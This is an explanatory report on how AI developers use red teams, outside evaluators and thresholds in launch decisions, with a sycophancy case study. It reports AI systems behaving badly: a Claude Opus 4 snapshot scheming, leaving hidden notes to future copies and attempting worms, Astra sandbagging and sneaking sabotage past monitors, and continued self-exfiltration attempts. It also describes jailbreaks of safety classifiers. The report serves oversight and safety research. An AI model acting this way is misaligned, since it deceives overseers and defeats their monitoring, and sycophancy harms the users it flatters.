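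Which checkpoint testers receive matters as much as how many days they have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Testing an early checkpoint has the opposite weakness, as Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 shows.

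### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage. Apollo gave the model system prompts that invited scheming. According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic reproduces in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes to future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

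Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming, but it schemed so often that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic said its own staff had seen similar behaviour. It attributed most of the results to a problem it had not yet fixed, the snapshot's excessive readiness to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also pointed to unrealistic details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", but still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

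Anthropic released a later version, for which it had no results from Apollo's tests. The company believed the final model would behave roughly like other released models in such scenarios, because it had tried similar scenarios with its own automated auditing tool.

That belief may well be right, and Anthropic's explanation fits the way Apollo wrote its prompts. But the evidence that the fix worked comes from Anthropic itself, using different tests. Anthropic also admits in the system card that a related fault survived. If the final model was already in the middle of an attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic had added training against this only very late. The company did not see an immediate threat, because models rarely started such attempts and it trusted its security to stop them.

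A commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the card overall and judged other companies' silence far worse, but called it a strange choice not to hire Apollo again for the final model. A second round would also have been useful because obeying almost any system prompt is a fault that can produce so many bad results that testers don't notice subtler problems until someone fixes it.

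Apollo's advice therefore had an ambiguous result. Anthropic didn't release the version Apollo had warned about, but it did release another version that Apollo hadn't tested. Readers know this only because Anthropic published the warning and disclosed that there was no retest.

### Faults that government testers reported

The best public accounts of fixes prompted by government testers came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and CAISI.

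Anthropic had both institutes attack several versions of its classifiers, including before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found that text with a false note saying a human had already reviewed it could get past an early classifier entirely, and Anthropic patched this. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the usual detection missed it. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking that particular encoding.

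Anthropic says that the institutes found faults both before and after deployment, but it doesn't say which faults were found when or how long they took to fix. The testers had recently used an automated system to turn a weak attack into an effective universal jailbreak, and the company was still using the result to improve its safeguards.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit them, but it then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI immediately reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day.

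The repair is impressive, but the flaws may not have been caught before release. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, but it later attacked the released product, and OpenAI doesn't say when the flaws were found. They were also partly in conventional software, which engineers can often fix much faster than they can retrain a model.

AISI's work with OpenAI is a clearer case of repair before launch. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI. Some led OpenAI to change the product, for example where harmful material could get in or out without triggering moderation. Others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further.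 According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and by the end a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it.

Weekly rounds were possible because most of this work was on layers outside the model. AISI retested the strengthened safeguards, so this is better evidence than Anthropic's belief about the final Claude Opus 4. But OpenAI doesn't report how long individual repairs took, or how many faults were still unfixed when the products launched. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, but leaves the details to the companies' posts.

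### A test between rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their results that August. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its own tests for misaligned behaviour and relaxed some external safeguards on its models so the other could test them.

All of these models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their release. But testing public models avoided the hardest problem with using a competitor as a tester, which is that its staff would learn what an unreleased model can do and when it might be released.

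A rival developer's staff have expertise and computing power that few institutes can match. They also gain when the other company looks careless, so a reader should check their methods before trusting an unfavorable result. A favorable result from a rival is more convincing, unless both companies have decided to avoid criticizing each other.

### Who sees the results first, and who may publish them

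The developer normally sees a finding first. This is sensible when the finding is a working attack, because publishing it before the flaw is fixed would help people who want to use it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before findings are published.

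The repair period before a finding is published can end after the release decision that the finding should inform. Suppose an outside tester reports the forged-prescription fault two weeks before launch, under an agreement that gives the developer 30 days before publication. If the developer launches on schedule, the public will learn about the fault 16 days after launch. The tester could publish a warning before launch, without the prompts, if the agreement allows it.

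OpenAI has required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing, according to contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts also made the outputs of an unreleased model, and anything a tester discovered by using it, confidential. A tester who thought a launch was a mistake could tell OpenAI, but needed its permission to tell anyone else before the launch. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and gives three examples of work published after such reviews, including METR's report on GPT-5.

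OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but a tester who hopes for another contract next year may still be reluctant to write something that would embarrass the company.

Testers can also be slow to tell the developer. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had sometimes exceeded the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test that began on 25 July. OpenAI has said it will establish clearer procedures for reporting such incidents. When the test itself might do damage, the agreement also needs a deadline for the tester to notify the developer.

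### Why a test is not an approval

Evaluators are often careful to say that they haven't approved a model. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage saying that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further) itself before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous capabilities. METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, without the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought evaluators should have.

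A tester with limited access can honestly report only on what they saw, which for Apollo was an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

Limited time has a similar effect. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Their report was still valuable, but nobody could certify a company's safety practices in six days.

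AISI and CAISI have another reason for caution, since they work with these companies through voluntary agreements. AISI says it aims to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers improve their security. If an institute began approving models, it would take responsibility for launches it had no power to prevent, and a developer that disliked its standards could stop inviting it to test models.

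People can also take a respected evaluator's name as a sign that a model is safe. A sentence such as "AISI tested this model before release" sounds reassuring even if AISI spent three days on a single risk and found several faults. A tester can reduce this problem by stating which checkpoint it tested, what access and how much time it had, and which subjects it didn't cover, and by asking the developer to include that statement wherever it uses the tester's name.

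### Advice that a developer can ignore

One objection to giving outside testers no power over release is that a company can ignore their report and launch anyway. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts much of this objection, and warns that evaluations from inside companies "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

Advice is harder to ignore once it is published. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for the review, so it couldn't easily dismiss the criticism as uninformed. Where the law requires a developer to report on its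 own safety, a regulator can also use a public disagreement like this as a starting point.

A developer can also respond to advice publicly. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it estimated the worst a malicious person could do with them. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Publishing a response like this takes little effort and lets readers judge the developer's reasons. It would be a reasonable minimum whenever a tester advises against a release.

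But publication works slowly, and only if people care about the findings. METR's review appeared about three months after the risk report, too late to affect a launch in the same month as the report. A company under heavy commercial pressure may also accept a week of bad press. The power to block a release would solve that problem, but the objections to letting a red team decide on release also apply to outside evaluators.

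### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about it and speak to staff. There were no standards yet for their access or reports.

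Publication quickly became a point of dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly from fear that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking approval over full reports.

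Anthropic has so far gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

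Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. The terms for Accenture, a consulting firm, were still unsettled when Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026) cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

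METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks later. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than whether a particular model is fit for release. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

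OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had signed agreements with four assessors in November. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and the table combines them with those Mother Jones reported.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
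| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a broader test of monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

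Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. One researcher told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that the industry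 has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees may be wary of talking in any case. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is true, an employee who knows about a badly handled finding now has a reason to keep quiet.

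By late November 2026, METR could publish from inside Anthropic without a veto, and Apollo had agreed terms for publishing from inside OpenAI. Neither company has announced that an evaluator may block a release, and Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI plans to give Transluce information on how test results inform its release decisions, a subject the first round of assessments leaves largely unexamined.

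## Turning findings into a launch decision

A week before the prescription chatbot is due to launch, the decision-maker has the red team's findings, the latest retest and perhaps a warning from an outside tester. A company can make the launch decision in three ways. The red team can advise while someone else decides, the red team can have the power to block the launch, or the company can set a threshold in advance and follow the result. Large developers mix these designs, but the weaknesses of each are easier to see when it is considered separately.

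### When the red team only advises

The main argument for limiting red teamers to an advisory role is that a launch decision depends on matters they don't measure or can't weigh. OpenAI's release of Astra is an example. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra respected security restrictions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But it was harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors.

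No test can show how much improvement in behaviour makes up for a given loss of oversight, so someone had to judge. OpenAI released the model, pointing out that the evasion had appeared largely in tests that told the model to evade. It also added monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

A red team that attacks one company's model also learns nothing about what people can already get elsewhere. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on risks of severe harm, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Without these conditions, a decision-maker in a hurry could usually justify a launch by pointing to a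 less careful competitor.

Giving the red team the power to stop a launch could also reduce its access to the model. Engineers would have a reason to show it less, for example by cleaning up a checkpoint before handing it over, and the red team would then lose the early weeks, when repairs are easiest. This is a serious worry for outside testers, who often depend on voluntary agreements. It is less serious for an internal red team because the company can order its engineers to hand over every checkpoint, although an order won't make them volunteer their doubts about one.

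A decision-maker can listen to advice and launch anyway. The managers in Ren and colleagues' interviews who wanted the blue team to win had heard the advice. A delay hurts the company immediately, while a fault may cause harm later, mostly to other people.

Advisers may also soften their recommendations. In its framework, OpenAI asks its internal advisory group to keep recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, since leaders are more likely to accept a narrow request than a broad one. But an adviser who expects a refusal may ask for less than they think necessary, and the records will then show that the decision-maker followed the advice.

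### When the red team can block a launch

A red team with the power to block a release doesn't have to persuade anyone in launch week. But a capable red team nearly always finds something, so an unlimited veto would mean nothing launches. The company has to decide which faults justify a block, how long a block lasts and who can lift it.

One workable version would let the red team block a launch for two weeks over a reproducible fault that it rates as severe. A named executive could lift the block sooner, but only by signing a written explanation. The executive would still make the final decision, but the launch would be delayed unless they acted. If the red team used this power before one launch in four, the average delay would be at most half a week per launch, which seems modest.

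A safety team's veto is weaker when the team is less independent. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish press report, chief research officer Mark Chen justified the merger by saying it would involve safety work much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. Earlier involvement helps with fixing problems, but the merger could also make it more awkward to block a launch, because the safety staff would be stopping a model that their own superiors had helped to build.

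The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, a company that can reorganise its testers can weaken their veto without overruling it. It could guard against this by requiring a board committee's consent before anyone removes the head of the red team or cuts the team's budget.

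If the red team can block a launch but doesn't, colleagues may assume that it has approved the model, when it may only have run out of time. Like an outside tester, the red team should state what it tested and what it didn't, even when it doesn't block the launch.

### When a threshold decides

If the company sets a threshold in February, agreeing that the chatbot may launch only below a certain attack success rate, nobody has to argue in April about what rate is acceptable.

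The people who choose the figure still have to use judgement. Clymer and colleagues show how much with a hypothetical developer that won't release a model if its estimated risk exceeds a fixed level. They first estimate the harm that people would do without the AI assistant, then the harm they would do with an assistant that has no safeguards. The red team's results show how much time an attacker would need to evade the safeguards, which lets the developer estimate how many attackers would give up or fail. The developer then subtracts the risk without any assistant from the risk with the safeguarded assistant, and compares the difference with its threshold.

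This is a careful way to connect red teaming to a decision, but it relies on experts' opinions about how attackers behave, including how much time a novice would be willing to spend. It also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the red teamers are more competent than the novices they represent. The example gives the developer a month to respond to rising risk, a period that Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in. Someone who opposed the launch could dispute any of these inputs, but would have to do so before the result was known.

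A threshold also covers only the faults that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks failed in new ways when some of the company's staff began using it. The existing tests had not captured these failures, so a stricter threshold on those tests would not have caught them. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access.

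Companies can also change a threshold when a model gets close to it. If a model reached the "Critical" capability level in OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In August 2026, when Astra was apparently close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI judged on 1 September that Astra met the threshold and released the model two days later.

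OpenAI was rewriting its rules with a particular model in mind, which setting a threshold early should prevent. This doesn't show that the company relaxed its rules, since it had paused a good deal of work on Astra and said it was tightening its safeguards.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards required for each, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

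Both changes were public, which is an advantage of written thresholds. Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy, but they may never find out if a decision-maker privately becomes more tolerant of risk.

### One success in 160 attempts

Suppose that in February the company set its threshold for the prescription chatbot at an attack success rate of at most 2 per cent. After a second repair in April, the red team sends 160 new prompts, once each, and one of them works.

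The observed rate is 1 ÷ 160, or about 0.6 per cent, which passes easily. But the rate may be this low by chance. If the true rate were 2.9 per cent, the red team would still see at most one success about one time in 20. The result therefore fails if judged by its one-sided 95 per cent upper limit of 2.9 per cent, which is the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with it.

Whether the model passes therefore depends on which of the two figures the rule counts.

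| Successes in 160 attempts | Observed rate | Upper limit | Result if the observed rate counts | Result if the upper limit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.9% | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.9% | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | 1.3% | 3.9% | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 1.9% | 4.8% | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 2.5% | 5.6% | Fail | Fail |

If the decision depends on the upper limit, a model passes only with a perfect score. That is harsh for a test of this size, since a model with a true rate of 1 per cent, half of what the company allows, would fail about 80 per cent of the time. If the decision depends on the observed rate instead, a model with a true rate of 4 per cent, twice what the company allows, would pass about 11 per cent of the time.

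The choice between the observed rate and the upper limit depends on which mistake is worse. A company might accept the observed rate for a fault that causes embarrassment, but it should use the upper limit for help with a biological weapon. Forged prescriptions fall in between, and reasonable people could choose either rule.

They need to choose a rule before the retest. Both rules will still be defensible afterwards, but someone who wants to launch on Monday will probably find the observed rate more convincing. The red team should report both figures whichever rule applies, so the decision-maker can see how much the choice of rule matters.

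A larger test makes the stricter rule fairer. With 600 attempts, the upper limit stays below 2 per cent if six or fewer attempts succeed. A model with a true rate of 1 per cent would pass about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the smaller test.

Adding attempts after a near miss, however, makes the rule easier to pass. After one success in 160 attempts, the company may be tempted to run another 76 and hope they all fail, because one success in 236 would pass the stricter rule. For a model whose true rate is exactly 2 per cent, this extra chance raises the probability of passing from about 4 to 6.7 per cent, more than the 5 per cent the rule was meant to allow. The rule should therefore fix the size of the test and the number of retests as well as the threshold.

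All of these figures are calculated as if the attempts were independent. By the same calculation as in the Portuguese example, 16 prompts sent ten times each would be equivalent to only 32 independent attempts. Even with no successes, the upper limit would be about 9 per cent, so the model could not have passed the stricter rule.

The 2 per cent threshold also needs a justification. At that rate, again assuming independent attempts, a user who tries 100 times has about an 87 per cent chance of getting instructions for a forgery at least once. The threshold may be adequate if the company bans accounts after a few suspicious requests. It would offer very little protection if people can download the model and attack it as often as they like.

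### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its decision process than about the people who make the decisions. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use. A model needs a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it can advance to the next stage.

The move to internal use is a large step because the model leaves its isolated research environment. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. Before this move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, replays records of real coding work to see how it tends to behave, and tests how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI introduced its blocking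 alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models at this stage.

Before external release, OpenAI runs a wider set of safety tests and attacks the model again with automated red teaming. It also reviews alerts from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. A red team's finding can therefore affect at least two decisions.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework describes the path from test result to decision in more detail, for risks of severe harm:

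1. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as expert red teaming.
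3. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group receives a second report, on the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions for release.
4. "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

Under this arrangement, the red team advises the advisory group, which in turn advises whoever makes the launch decision. The group doesn't rely on the indicative thresholds alone, but also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This lets it distrust a reassuring score, for example if it thinks the test was weak, but could also let it excuse a bad one.

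The November 2026 post is less definite. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. It doesn't specify who makes them. The wording may be looser because the post covers more decisions, and the advisory group can hardly examine every change to an internal tool. For a major public release, though, a reader would want to know that the group's review was required.

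### Who decides at Google and Anthropic

Google sets child safety thresholds that models must meet before launch, and the Gemini 3.5 Flash model card reports that the model met them. The card doesn't include the thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were or by how much the model passed.

For its content policies more generally, Google DeepMind reports only how the model compares with its predecessor. With this kind of comparison, small declines can add up. If each new model could be one percentage point worse than the last and still count as similar, the fifth new model could be five points worse than the original.

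For its most severe risks, Google sets an alert threshold below the level it considers critical. Earlier models in the Gemini 3 series had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so Google tested Gemini 3.5 Flash further there and found that it remained below the critical level. This is a sensible use of a threshold, because the first score only triggers more testing and nobody has to defend a launch based on a single score. In the other fields, Google relied mainly on results from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a generally more capable model, and judged that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach a critical level. The card does not name who made that judgement or who approved the launch.

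Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that covers how the company makes development and deployment decisions. The version of 8 July 2026 has a section on governance and another on external review, including how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they receive. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anyone checking who had authority over a particular launch therefore needs the governance section in force that day.

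An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. A red teamer could use this channel if a manager buried a finding, although it is much weaker than the power to stop a launch. Some of Anthropic's internal reviews are also advisory. The team that spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview before wide staff use recommended going ahead, so someone else presumably made the decision.

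### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the document gives a good idea of what these rules mean for the division of roles. Under the California law, it is OpenAI's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it organises the work. Under the EU code, it is the public summary of the company's safety and security framework.

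OpenAI commits to withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. If it accepts the risk, it documents why, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts. It also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate this justification.

The framework assigns responsibility to companies and boards more clearly than to individuals. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code, and its board oversees these risks for EU purposes. A separate company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with the California law. If OpenAI has understood its duties correctly, both sets of rules require a developer to have a written process for deciding on a launch and to make someone responsible for it, but neither requires the developer to let its red team block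 a launch.

These duties also cover only some of a red team's findings. OpenAI's definition of the relevant risks includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A chatbot that helps people forge prescriptions would usually fall far below that threshold, so the company would have to rely on its own rules and any ordinary laws that apply when deciding whether to launch it. New York's RAISE Act will add further duties for frontier developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

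### What the decision record should hold

A decision record lets someone who wasn't involved see what the decision-maker knew and why they went ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains some useful parts of one. Its safeguards report should list the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence. OpenAI also documents the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations.

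A full record also needs the name of the person who decided and the views of anyone who disagreed. For the prescription chatbot, an invented record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Release candidate of 14 April, the same checkpoint that the red team retested |
| Finding | Helps users who claim a medical job to forge prescriptions; 60 of 400 attempts worked on 3 March |
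| Repairs | Two rounds of further training |
| Retests | After the first repair, 18 of 160 held-out attempts worked; after the second, 1 of 160 new attempts |
| Launch rule | Upper limit of at most 2 per cent, fixed on 10 February |
| Result | Observed rate 0.6 per cent, upper limit 2.9 per cent: fail |
| Remaining risk | A persistent user could probably still get a forgery; nobody has tested long conversations |
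| Dissent | The head of the red team wanted to delay the launch until the model passed a test of 600 attempts |
| Decision | Release to 5,000 existing customers, with monitoring; full release only after the larger test |
| Decided by | Marta Lindqvist, chief operating officer, 20 April |
| Reopen if | Monitoring finds a forged prescription, or the modelling team trains the model further |

The chatbot failed its threshold, and Lindqvist released it anyway to a limited group. That may be a reasonable decision, since monitored use by a few thousand known customers carries less risk than a public launch. The record shows that this was an exception and that Lindqvist approved it, so anyone who objects knows whom to ask. An entry such as "leadership approved the launch" would not identify who made the decision.

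Lindqvist should sign the record before the launch, because people who know how a launch turned out tend to remember their reasons differently. The company should also keep a record when it decides to delay or cancel. If it documents only its launches, nobody can later check whether it treats similar findings the same way.

The same approach can apply well before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to reach.

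Recording dissent takes a few minutes and becomes more useful over time. After ten launches, the company can compare the objections with what users managed to do. If the head of the red team objected four times and serious harm followed three of those launches, the next objection deserves more weight. If nothing went wrong after any of the four launches, the red team may be rating its findings too severely, or the safeguards missing from its tests may be preventing harm.

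## When findings and the launch date conflict

Companies rarely publish their decision records, so when safety findings conflict with a launch plan, outsiders have to piece together what happened from company posts, system cards, press reports and the accounts of people who have resigned.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after the rollout began. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

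OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

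Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some experts who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

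Whoever decided on the launch knew about the testers' unease. OpenAI says it weighed that unease against the good measurements and launched because users had liked the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who writes a blog about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

He is probably right, but the measurements were also weaker than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings. A model that flatters people should do well on that test. Retesting a fix on the prompts used to train it has the same flaw.

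The testers' evidence was weak in a different way, because a feeling that something is off isn't a reproducible finding. Someone might have turned it into one within a day or two by writing, say, 100 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan, then counting how many plans the old and new models endorsed. If the old model had endorsed 12 and the new one 31, the difference of 19 percentage points would have been more than three times its standard error of about 5.7 points, and much harder for a decision-maker to dismiss. But the testers would first have had to guess that sycophancy was the problem, and some of them were thinking about tone.

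OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was an indirect measurement or a tester's judgement. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether any of them asked for a delay.

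### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

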